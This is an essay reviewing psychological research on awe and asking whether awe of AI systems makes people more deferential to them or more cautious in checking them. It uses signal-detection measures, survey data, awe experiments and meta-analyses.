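# Does awe of AI systems make people more cautious or more deferential?

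## The question, and how to tell caution from deference

Awe is the emotion people feel before something vast that their existing understanding cannot take in. Psychologists have mostly studied it using mountains, night skies and storms. AI systems are a newer possible source of awe, because developers train them on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and nobody can fully trace how they arrive at an answer. Some descriptions of AI emphasize these features. It is much less clear how awe affects the people who use AI, supervise it, or vote for those who regulate it.

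One prediction is that awe makes people feel small before an AI system and therefore ready to defer to it. Another is that awe makes people notice the limits of their understanding, so they become more cautious and look harder. Each has some support from laboratory research on awe, but nearly all of that research was done without AI. Testing these predictions on AI requires definitions of deference and caution that a study could tell apart, and everyday talk of "trusting AI" badly blurs the two.

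### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is, roughly, the belief that a system will do its job well enough to depend on. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates three things called trust: the judgement that a system deserves trust, the attitude of being willing to rely on it, and trusting behaviour. The first two are states of mind, while the third is an act, more clearly called reliance.

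Trusting a system and relying on it are different, and people often do one without the other. A driver may think her navigation app is excellent and still take her usual road to her sister's house. A tourist may think the same app is poor but follow it through Naples because he has no map. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time, cut their workload or find out what it can do. Everett and colleagues describe one cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much in response to either.

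Over-reliance is acting on a system's incorrect output when one could have checked it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, whether or not the person could have known better. The narrower definition suits a question about checking, because awe can't explain why someone didn't check when checking was impossible.

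Deference is accepting a system's output because of its source, without checking it on its merits. Suppose a pharmacy assistant enters a dose only because the software suggested it, and the dose is right. She has deferred but not over-relied, because there was no error to catch. If the software had suggested a wrong dose, the same habit would have led her to enter it.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes between letting an AI's verdict replace one's own reasons and adding it to them as one more reason, perhaps a heavy one. Suppose a doctor reads a scan as clean, but the AI flags a tumour. She lets the verdict replace her reasons if she drops her own reading, and adds it to them if she weighs the flag against that reading. A decent argument for dropping it is that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own opinion can only make the result worse. Lange replies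 that the source is still fallible and its verdict may not take into account what the user knows, though a good track record tempts users to assume that it does.

Even so, Lange holds that a user should by default defer to a system with a well-established advantage. The exceptions are when the question lies outside the field where the system has proved reliable, the system has shown bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system probably missed. The worry is that awe might make people defer even when one of these exceptions applies.

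*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that seeing a system as human-like is not enough to make people defer to it. People would not ask most other humans to calculate a dosage, even though those humans have minds. On this account, human-likeness makes it possible to defer to the system, and a perception that it has superior knowledge or authority gives people a reason to do so. If this is right, and if awe of an AI system includes a sense of its superiority, awe should push people towards deference. Both assumptions need evidence, and the paper is a conceptual argument that reports no experiment.

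Of these terms, receptivity is the easiest to mistake for deference. It means willingness to use AI or to have it used. A patient may be delighted that his hospital uses an AI system to read X-rays and still insist that a radiologist look at them too. A study showing that awed people are more willing to use AI is evidence of receptivity, but it doesn't show whether they would catch the system's mistakes.

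### Two kinds of caution

Caution means checking outputs before acting on them, or supporting rules and institutions that require or carry out such checks. Usually, different people do these two things.

The first kind of caution is that of the operator, a person whose job is to use, review or supervise an AI system's work. An editor who checks every date in an AI-written summary, finds them all correct and prints the summary is cautious and also relies on the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this monitoring as a search for cues that something has gone wrong, and lists what can make it fail: a badly designed interface, too little time, or an overseer who lacks attention, motivation or training. An emotion could plausibly change the overseer's attention and motivation, but not the interface.

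The second kind belongs to citizens, and it is common in the United States. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. An AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that about eight in ten want AI kept under human control. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, and AI's heaviest users also wanted it.

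Checking AI answers is less common. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of American adults had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the previous week. In a worldwide study, KPMG (2025) reports that 70% of people think regulation is necessary, while 66% of those who use AI at work rely on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

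If both polls describe the population correctly, at least 11% of all adults both back safety standards and acted on an unchecked answer last week, since 86% did the first and more than 25% did the second. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, shows a similar overlap within one sample. In that poll, 76% said they could trust AI information only some of the time or hardly ever, and 27% said they had never used AI tools, so at least roughly half of adults had used AI while doubting what it told them. The real overlaps are probably larger. Differences by age also suggest an overlap. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, while adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

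None of this proves widespread deference, since the unchecked answers may be about trivial things, such as a film's running time. It does show that one person can fear AI and still defer to it. A benefits clerk can sign a petition for stricter AI laws and then approve an AI system's decisions without reading them. So if awe raises support for regulation in an experiment, we still don't know whether it makes people like the clerk check the system's decisions. Awe could make people both more cautious about AI policy and more deferential when they use AI at work.

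### One hundred recommendations

Operators' caution is convenient to study because researchers can count it. Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and four operators each decide which to accept. An operator can make a mistake by rejecting a right recommendation or by accepting a wrong one.

| Operator | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Mistakes |
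|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72 | 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Deferential | 78 | 16 | 2 + 16 = 18 |
| Careful | 72 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Suspicious | 56 | 5 | 24 + 5 = 29 |

The baseline and deferential operators make 18 mistakes each, so a study that recorded only accuracy would find no difference between them. But the deferential operator let through 16 of the 20 errors, while the baseline operator let through 10. An operator who accepted everything without reading it would make just 20 mistakes. When the machine is usually right, giving up on supervision lowers accuracy very little, though one of the missed errors may matter.

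Counting how often people agree with the AI does no better. The baseline operator accepts 82 recommendations, the careful one 76 and the suspicious one 61. The careful and suspicious operators both rely on the AI less than the baseline operator does, but only the careful one has improved. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported the rate of agreement, but neither measure shows whether people relied on the right advice.

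Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If acting on a wrong recommendation does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, the baseline operator's total is 8 + 100 = 108, the deferential operator's is 162, the careful one's is 48 and the suspicious one's is 74. The suspicious operator, who makes the most mistakes, now does better than the baseline, and does so whenever a missed error does more than 3.2 times the harm of a needless rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a standard of acceptance too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as a standard too strict for them.

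### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, splits an operator's record into two numbers. Let H be the share of right advice the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong advice. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread). In a large population, someone taller than 90% of people is 1.28 standard deviations above the average height, so z(0.90) = 1.28. Half the population is below the average, so z(0.50) = 0, and shares under one half give negative numbers, such as z(0.20) = −0.84. The conversion gives more weight to gains near the extremes, which are harder to make. Going from 50% to 60% raises z by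 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10.

The operator forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, so those of right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains sensitivity (d′) as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the operator cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The operator accepts every recommendation that seems sounder than some cut-off. Bias (c) is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and it is negative when the operator is readier to accept and positive when the operator is readier to reject.

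| Operator | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Deferential | 0.975 | 0.80 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 1.12 | −1.40 |
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Suspicious | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.52 | −0.67 | 1.20 | 0.08 |

The two operators with 18 mistakes differ clearly on these measures. The deferential one distinguishes right from wrong almost as well as the baseline but has a far lower cut-off, c. The careful and suspicious operators both have higher cut-offs than the baseline, but the careful one's d′ rose from 1.28 to 2.12, while the suspicious one's fell slightly. We can therefore test both predictions about awe: c should fall if awe makes operators yield, and d′ should rise if it makes them look harder. If c rises and d′ doesn't change, awe has only made them more likely to say no.

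An experiment has shown bias shifting without a significant change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working alone. Those who knew more about such puzzles were no less prone to this shift. The study's c measures how readily people say a theme is present, not how readily they accept the AI's advice, so it does not measure deference directly.

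Papers define a "hit" differently, so a reader has to check which definition is in use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts a corrected error as a hit, so someone who accepts everything the AI says gets a positive c, where the table above would give a negative one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines a hit as the table does, but includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because accepting advice one already agreed with is not evidence of deference. Across ten datasets, people in these cases adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and had a strong tendency to keep their own answer. People therefore do not always tend to defer to AI to begin with,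 whatever effect awe has on them.

The measures are also unstable in small samples. If the careful operator had accepted five wrong recommendations instead of four, d′ would drop from 2.12 to 1.96. And if someone accepts all 80 correct recommendations, z(H) is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to the number accepted and a whole case to the total, which turns 80 out of 80 into 80.5 out of 81.

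### Terms from the experiments

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which treatment, such as whether a participant watches a film of a mountain range or a film about something dull. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in temperament, age and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from luck. In a survey that compares people who happen to feel awe with people who don't, the groups may already differ in other ways that explain the result.

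Preregistration guards against flexible analysis by having researchers file their predictions and analysis plan before they see the data. Someone who tests twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result even if no real effects exist. Without a filed plan, readers may never learn about the outcomes that showed nothing.

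A regression coefficient is the estimated change in an outcome that goes with a one-unit change in another variable, while the rest of the variables in the model stay the same. In Benk and Miller's experiment, getting a bare AI recommendation instead of no help had a coefficient of −0.19 on c. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses the estimate's margin of error, runs from roughly −0.31 to −0.07 and excludes zero. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For a design that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation, the coefficient was −0.09, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.03. That result is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the first one.

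Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so reviewers often compare them using a standardised difference, g. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The groups still overlap a great deal at g = 0.5, where a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other about 64 times in 100.

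Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how an effect comes about. Suppose awe makes people feel smaller by half a point on a scale, and each extra point of smallness goes with four more acceptances per 100 recommendations. Researchers multiply the two to get an indirect effect of two acceptances per 100, and report that smallness "mediates" the effect of awe on acceptance. But they randomly assigned only awe, so the link between smallness and acceptance may not be causal. Perhaps agreeable people both feel small and accept recommendations more readily, in which case the link reflects temperament, and the calculation still gives two. Better evidence would require a further experiment that randomly assigns smallness itself, which is hard because most things that make people feel small also change their mood.

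## What awe is, and whether AI can inspire it

Most researchers use Keltner and Haidt's definition of awe, from *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (2003). Under this definition, every clear case of awe involves perceived vastness and a need for accommodation, meaning pressure to revise one's picture of the world.

A canyon is vast in size, but power, ability and ideas can be vast too. The term "accommodation" comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, as Negami (2020) explains in *Investigating Positive and Threat-Based Awe in Natural and Built Environments*. Its opposite is assimilation, which means fitting something new into an idea one already has. A historian who tries a chatbot and thinks of it as a search engine that writes in full sentences has assimilated it. If it then finds a flaw in her unpublished argument, she has to accommodate it by changing her idea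 of what software can do. Keltner and Haidt left open whether the attempt to accommodate has to succeed for someone to feel awe, and speculated that success and failure produce different kinds of it.

They added five judgements that can make awe more pleasant or more unpleasant: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. Exceptional ability most obviously applies to AI. Threat applies for people who expect AI to take their jobs or cause greater harm, and the supernatural applies for people who treat a chatbot as an oracle.

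This definition doesn't exclude AI, but the vastness of AI is mostly invisible. Chatbot users see a text box, and few will ever see the data centre behind it, so their sense of its vastness has to come from what it does or what they have heard about it. Descriptions therefore probably influence awe of AI more than a guidebook influences awe of a waterfall, whose size visitors can see for themselves.

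### Awe before a powerful leader

Keltner and Haidt also suggested that awe began as a low-status person's response to a powerful leader, and that the devotion it produced helped hold groups together. This is the oldest argument in modern awe research for expecting awe to make people more deferential. If this is right, mountains and cathedrals trigger a response that first kept subordinates loyal, and an impressive machine might trigger it too.

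Keltner and Haidt based their proposal on a review of writing about awe in religion, philosophy, sociology and psychology, rather than on experiments. That writing can show that people have long connected awe with rulers and gods, but not that awe of leaders came first or that awe causes obedience.

No one knows for sure why awe evolved, as a white paper from the John Templeton Foundation (2018) acknowledges. One rival theory is that awe drew early humans to places with wide views, where they could see predators coming. Another is that it pushed people to take in new information, which would favour caution over deference if it favours either. Keltner's emphasis has also changed. In *The expression of awe*, Keltner and Monroy (2026) describe its function as helping individuals become part of groups through sharing and cooperation, and people can cooperate with a group without obeying its leader.

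There is little laboratory evidence that awe makes people submissive. Negami describes a 2016 experiment by Joye and Dewitte in which people moved a computer mouse more slowly after seeing skyscrapers than after seeing low buildings. The experimenters interpreted this as freezing, a response to threat, but freezing is not the same as accepting someone's judgement. *Small but still significant* (Edwards et al., 2025) found that awe makes people feel smaller but not insignificant, which fits poorly with the idea that it makes them submissive.

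Still, I would not expect studies of awe at landscapes to reveal much about obedience, because landscapes don't give instructions, while leaders do, and so does an AI system that recommends a drug dose. If awe makes people obey only when the source of their awe gives instructions, most awe experiments could not have detected this effect.

### Fear, surprise, admiration and wonder

Awe is easy to confuse with other reactions to an impressive machine. Under the definition, they differ in whether the machine seems vast and whether it fits what the person already believes. The examples below involve a hypothetical AI system in a hospital.

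| Emotion | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Danger, whether or not one understands it | A radiographer expects the system to cost her job |
| Surprise | Anything unexpected, large or small | It labels a photograph of a sandwich as a fracture |
| Admiration | Great skill that fits what one already believes | It reads X-rays as well as the best specialist, as everyone had predicted |
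| Wonder | Something puzzling that need not be vast | It guesses a patient's age from one fingernail |
| Awe | Something vast that one's understanding cannot take in | From one routine scan it forecasts dozens of diseases, years ahead, which nobody thought possible |

Keltner and Monroy review evidence that people express awe differently from interest, fear and surprise. When researchers asked students in five countries to act out awe, they typically raised their eyebrows, smiled, dropped their jaws and moved their heads back. To act out interest, they nodded. People who judged photographs of faces and bodies also told awe apart from fear and surprise. But the students were only imagining a waterfall, and Keltner and Monroy acknowledge that few if any studies have recorded how people look when they feel awe spontaneously.

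Awe is hardest to distinguish from wonder. Some philosophers treat wonder as a milder form of awe, and Negami notes that when one study asked participants what "awe" meant to them, they gave words such as "wonder", "surprising" and "amazing". *Unveiling the underlying structure of awe in virtual reality* (2024) distinguishes an everyday awe, which is pleasant and close to wonder, from a more intense kind that mixes good and bad feelings. A survey respondent who ticks "awe" for a chatbot's good limerick probably means the everyday kind.

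### Exceeded expectations

An AI system can violate expectations by doing far better than anyone expected or by doing something that makes no sense. *Awe arises in reaction to exceeded rather than disconfirmed expectancies* (2023) reports two experiments, with 823 participants in total, on which kind of violation produces awe. The experiments address a puzzle for the theory that awe follows violated expectations, which is that a red queen of spades violates expectations but inspires awe in hardly anyone.

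In the experiments, participants felt awe when something exceeded their expectations, but not when it merely contradicted them. When the researchers mapped how participants' judgements went together, vastness and uniqueness were central to awe, while uncertainty and inconsistency were at the edge.

Suppose a lawyer expects an AI system to write a passable summary of a contract. If it also spots a conflict with a statute that three partners had missed, it has exceeded her expectations. If it writes a good summary but dates the contract to 1066, it has contradicted them. If the finding carries over to AI, only spotting the conflict will inspire awe. That would be a problem for the prediction that awe makes people careful, because the strange error is the better reason to check the rest of the summary, yet it would produce little awe.

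The finding also makes it harder to show that awe causes deference, because people feel this kind of awe when they see evidence that the system is good. If the lawyer relies on the system more after the statute episode, awe may have swayed her, or she may have drawn a sensible conclusion from what she saw.

Contradicted expectations may still produce some awe. McPhetres and Shtulman (2021), in *Piloerection is not a reliable physiological correlate of awe*, showed students videos about gravity and buoyancy, some with outcomes that violated expectations. The videos with unexpected outcomes inspired more awe than those with expected ones, by a standardised difference of 0.77. A montage of nature scenes inspired more awe than the unexpected videos, by a further 1.21. With AI, an apparent error can also turn out to be a success, as when a chess program gives up its queen for no visible reason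 and then wins.

### Threat-based awe

Gordon, Stellar and colleagues (2017), in *The dark side of the sublime*, tested whether awe has a more negative variant, which people feel before vast and threatening things such as tornadoes. This threat-based awe comes with fear and powerlessness. Negami reports that in one of their studies, how threatened people felt predicted their heart rate and skin conductance, while how much awe they felt did not. The effects were small, but the physical response seems to come from the threat.

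Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022), however, argue in *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe* that threat-based awe is a mixed emotion rather than a purely negative one. Positive awe can also include a sense of threat. In *Strengthened social ties in disasters* (2023), threat ratings averaged 4.93 for positive awe and 6.25 for threat-based awe.

Powerlessness is the part most relevant to deference, since someone who feels powerless may see no point in checking. Negami tested it by showing each participant three two-minute videos: landscapes from the BBC's *Planet Earth*, a tornado, and instructions for building a garden wall. Participants rated their powerlessness after each one. Negami ran the study twice and added a question about fear the second time. These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

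| Video | Powerlessness (116 people) | Fear (63 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 3.26 | 1.41 |
| Tornado | 3.59 | 3.35 |
| Garden wall | 2.12 | 1.10 |

The tornado video was clearly more frightening than the landscape video, but the difference in powerlessness was less certain. Its p-value was 0.014, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 1.4% of the time if the two videos had the same effect. Negami was running 11 tests and so used a stricter threshold of 0.005, which this result did not meet. Gordon and colleagues had found a difference in powerlessness only after adjusting for how small people felt.

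The larger gap is between the two awe videos and the one about building a garden wall. Even beautiful landscapes left people feeling less in control, which suggests that awe of AI might do so without any fear. But learning to build a wall may make viewers feel unusually capable, which would exaggerate the gap. The questions were also mostly about control over one's life, and someone who feels little of that can still double-check an invoice.

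A threatening subject doesn't always produce threat-based awe. Negami tried to produce it by editing together existing footage of blank-fronted skyscrapers, shot from ground level, but most participants reported positive awe. Writers who try to alarm readers about AI could likewise inspire positive awe. People can feel threat-based awe about human creations, though. In Behavioral Scientist's *Seeking a Science of Awe*, Keltner gives the climate crisis as an example of "dark awe".

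### Integral and incidental awe

Integral awe is awe at the thing a person is judging. Incidental awe comes from something else and carries over into the judgement. If an insurance clerk watches a film about storms at lunch and then reviews an AI system's decisions, any awe left over from the film is incidental, while any awe at the system's own performance is integral.

Nearly all awe studied in the laboratory is incidental, meaning that its source is unrelated to the judgment being measured. Participants watch footage of mountains and then answer questions about God, or recall a moment of awe and then face an ethical decision. Technology also rarely appears in data from outside the laboratory. *Strengthened social ties in disasters* sorted 486 experiences of awe by cause, and nature accounted for 343 of them. It had no category for technology, and only eight experiences fell under "other".

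Incidental awe helps researchers separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of evidence about an AI system. People learn nothing about a system's accuracy from watching mountains, so if they then check its work less, they have no new evidence to justify doing so. With integral awe, people get evidence about the system along with the emotion. They should accept more from a system that is right 95 times in 100 than from one that is right 80 times, whatever they feel about it.

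But someone who feels small beside a mountain may not feel small beside software. Generalizing from incidental to integral awe assumes that the emotion works the same way whatever its source, and the leader proposal gives a reason to doubt that. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read either an awe-laden or a plain description of the system, then give everyone the same 100 recommendations with the same 20 errors. Any difference in d′ or c would then come from the description, since the system's performance would be identical.

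### How researchers induce and measure awe

Researchers have induced awe with written memories, photographs, stories, music, videos and real experiences (*The proximal experience of awe*, 2019). They usually ask participants how much awe they felt. Pérez, Lench and colleagues (2023) combined 84 such studies, with 487 measured effects and 17,801 participants. Images, videos, memories and real settings all produced awe, and awe had similar effects whether it came from a positive or a threatening context. Few of the studies compared awe with negative emotions, so there is limited evidence that its effects differ from those of fear.

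A film that raises awe usually raises other feelings too. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026), in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, showed 625 people online a film of Yosemite, a film of funny animals or a dull interview. On a scale from 1 to 11, awe averaged 7.70 after Yosemite and 4.25 after the interview, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. General positive feeling also rose, by about 0.9. If the Yosemite group had then behaved differently from the interview group, good mood could have been the reason. The funny-animal film is a better comparison because it left people in nearly as good a mood with much less awe.

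These films and the team's other methods raised awe but generally did not produce the effects that earlier experiments had reported. Graziosi and colleagues also note that researchers find vastness much easier to produce and measure than a need for accommodation. This is a particular problem for research on AI, which looks small on a screen and would have to inspire awe largely by upsetting people's ideas of what a machine can do.

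A single question about awe relies on participants' own understanding of the word. Negami instead gave participants definitions of positive and threat-based awe and asked which, if either, matched their experience. Another option is the scale in *The development of the Awe Experience Scale (AWE-S)* (Yaden and colleagues, 2019), which has separate questions for vastness, accommodation, a shrinking self, connectedness, altered time and physical reactions.

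Reports of physical reactions are somewhat suspect. McPhetres and Shtulman showed students three videos, including a virtual-reality film of the northern lights, with cameras strapped to their forearms. Across the videos, 59% reported goosebumps, but the cameras found them in only about 3% of viewings. The 59% includes anyone who answered above "not at all", and the students knew what the cameras were for. Goosebumps may not be part of awe, so the reported awe could still be real. But people evidently report physical reactions they did not have when those reactions seem to fit a film, and they might do the same with awe.

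### Three hard cases

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

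The proof is vast. Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take about 197 days. The need for accommodation is harder to establish. Someone who works at the company that built Claude may have expected to be outpaced, and being outpaced by a machine doesn't always inspire awe, as cars show. Alpöge's remark could just as well express admiration or relief. A number theorist elsewhere who had spent thirty years on the problem and heard the news without warning would be more likely to feel awe.

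Neither mathematician defers to Claude by accepting the theorem, because a computer has checked every step of the proof. The number theorist would be deferring if the Riemann proof led her to accept Claude's next argument unchecked.

The second case is a retired electrician who has never used a chatbot and asks one to explain a letter from the tax office. It answers clearly within seconds. This exceeds his expectations, but he has seen only one paragraph, and "surprise" or "admiration" would be enough to describe his reaction. Suppose he then spends the evening asking about Roman plumbing, his grandson's chemistry homework and a hymn he half remembers. The range of its knowledge begins to seem vast, and he can no longer think of it as just a clever tool for explaining letters. If he had taken part in an experiment and seen only one impressive answer, the researchers might have missed the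 awe. And if he had come to expect an all-knowing machine from watching films, the same evening might have disappointed him, so grand descriptions of AI could sometimes reduce awe by raising expectations.

The third is a translator who has used the same system every working day for two years. It is as capable as when it first astonished her, but she now expects what it can do. By Keltner and Haidt's definition, she should feel little awe, although a much better model or a passing thought about how the system works might revive it. She may still approve its translations without reading them, out of habit or because they are usually good. If researchers find that experienced users check too little, they can't assume that awe is the cause.

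## The small self: does feeling small mean giving way?

People who describe a moment of awe often say that it made them feel small. Psychologists call this the small self, the sense that oneself and one's concerns are small beside something larger, and many of them use it to explain how awe changes behaviour. It also supplies a short argument that awe of AI makes people defer to it:

1. Awe makes people feel small.
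2. People who feel small give their own judgement less weight.
3. That weight passes to whatever inspired the awe.

If all three steps hold, a junior accountant who is in awe of an AI system that audits company accounts will trust her own reading of the accounts less and the system's more, including when she is right. Researchers have run many experiments on the first step, but mostly to explain generosity, and people can be generous without doubting their own judgement.

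### Five studies of awe and generosity

Piff, Dietze and colleagues report five studies of awe and prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits other people, in *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (2015). They excluded 40 of the 2,078 participants from the analysis.

The largest study was a survey of 1,519 American adults, who rated how strongly they tended to feel awe and six other positive emotions. Each person then got ten raffle tickets, for a prize of either $10 or $500, and could give any number of them to a stranger who had none. On average they gave away 4.24. With the other emotions, age, gender and ethnicity held constant, each extra point on the seven-point awe scale was associated with giving about 0.17 more tickets, so someone at the top of the scale would give about one ticket more than someone at the bottom. Compassion and contentment were associated with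 slightly more giving than awe was. For the $10 prize alone, the relationship between awe and giving was not statistically significant.

The other four studies were randomized experiments. In one, 75 adults wrote about a natural scene that had awed them, an achievement they were proud of, or something ordinary they had done. They then rated how likely they were to act selfishly in eight situations, such as keeping the extra $10 when a café clerk gives too much change. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant more ethical choices, the awe group averaged 4.24 and the other two groups 3.60 each.

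Next, 254 students each watched one of three five-minute films, which showed mountains and canyons, animals behaving comically, or a man explaining how to build a kitchen countertop. Each student could then share ten raffle entries with a stranger. Those who saw the landscapes gave 5.21 on average, compared with 4.50 for those who saw the animals and 4.31 for those who saw the countertop film. The gap between the two nature films is small, at about 0.28 standard deviations.

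An online experiment with 100 people used two less conventional sources of awe. One film showed tornadoes and volcanoes, which inspire threat-based awe, and the other showed drops of coloured water hitting milk in extreme slow motion. Participants then made nine choices about dividing points with an imaginary partner. In one, they could keep 540 points and give 280, or both get 480. They chose the equal split an average of 6.33 times after the tornado film, 5.91 times after the milk film and 3.87 times after the countertop film. The points had no cash value, so participants gave up no money by being fair. The milk film is still encouraging for anyone hoping to apply this research to AI, because it inspired awe with something tiny on a screen.

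The last experiment took 90 students outdoors, one at a time, to a grove of eucalyptus trees more than 200 feet tall on the Berkeley campus. Some looked up at the trees for a minute, while the others stood in almost the same spot and looked up at a building. The experimenter, who did not know the hypothesis, then spilled a box of 11 pens. Students who had looked at the trees picked up an average of 7.70 pens, compared with 7.02 for the others. The tree group also scored lower on a questionnaire about entitlement and thought they deserved $3.57 for taking part, compared with $5.74 for the building group.

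All four experiments found a significant effect on their main outcome, with p-values from 0.005 to 0.037. Even if the true effects are as large as the measured ones, four new experiments of the same size would all find significant effects only about one time in five. The researchers may therefore have been somewhat lucky, and the real effects may be smaller.

Three of the experiments also measured the small self. On seven-point scales, the awe groups averaged between 4.57 and 5.27 and the comparison groups between 3.01 and 4.11. This difference is not strong evidence that awe makes people feel small, because the statements people rated were mostly about vastness. The writing experiment used one statement, about feeling "the presence of something greater than myself", and only one of the four statements used after the landscape film mentioned feeling small. Awe by definition involves something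 vast, so awed people would agree with most of these statements whether or not they felt diminished.

The tornado and milk experiment included five questions about feeling diminished and five about sensing something greater. In a mediation analysis, feeling diminished accounted for part of awe's effect on sharing, but sensing something greater did not. For the tornado film alone, neither feeling accounted for part of the effect.

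### What 221 studies add

*The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 221 studies. In surveys, awe and prosocial behaviour had a correlation of 0.37, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. In experiments, awe raised prosocial behaviour by 0.59 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.69). The analysis covers 620 results from 2,961,227 participants, about 97% of whom were in a single study.

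Awe's effect varies widely between experiments. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.6, as large as the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, awe does nothing or makes people less generous in about one experiment in six. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a wider meta-analysis, also starts from inconsistent results, so the inconsistency isn't limited to awe.

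Culture explains some of the variation. Experiments in collectivist cultures, mostly in China, found an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.28 in individualist cultures such as the United States. Awe also had a larger effect on questionnaires and laboratory games (about 0.6) than on real acts of help such as picking up pens (0.34). Any effect on whether American operators check an AI system's work might therefore be well below the overall figure.

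Lin and colleagues also looked for publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. They ran four statistical checks, including a funnel plot, which plots each result against its study's precision so that missing small studies leave a visible gap. Their comparison of published and unpublished work is easier to interpret. The average effect was 0.52 in published experiments and 0.64 in unpublished ones, many of which were theses. Selective publication would make the published average higher. However, the difference was not significant, and the comparison can't detect whether researchers tried several analyses and reported only the best one, which can happen in theses too. Graziosi and colleagues' replications mostly failed, which is a reason to expect the true average to be lower.

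Even if the average is right, feeling small explains only a small part of it. In Lin and colleagues' mediation analysis, self-diminishment accounted for 18% of the relationship between awe and prosocial behaviour. Self-transcendence, a sense of connection to something beyond oneself, accounted for 21%, so the two together accounted for less than half.

### What exactly feels small

Piff and colleagues measured the small self only once, after the film or the writing. Edwards et al. measured it before and after, in four experiments. In each, participants used sliders to set the sizes of a figure representing themselves and a circle representing their surroundings.

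People felt smaller after watching a film of the northern lights or a film of landscapes, but not after writing about a past experience of awe or looking at photographs of nature. In the writing experiment, which had 603 participants, people who wrote about their ordinary week felt bigger afterwards, so the awe group seemed small by comparison even though its members' sense of their own size had not changed. A similar change in the comparison group could explain some of the differences that Piff and colleagues found.

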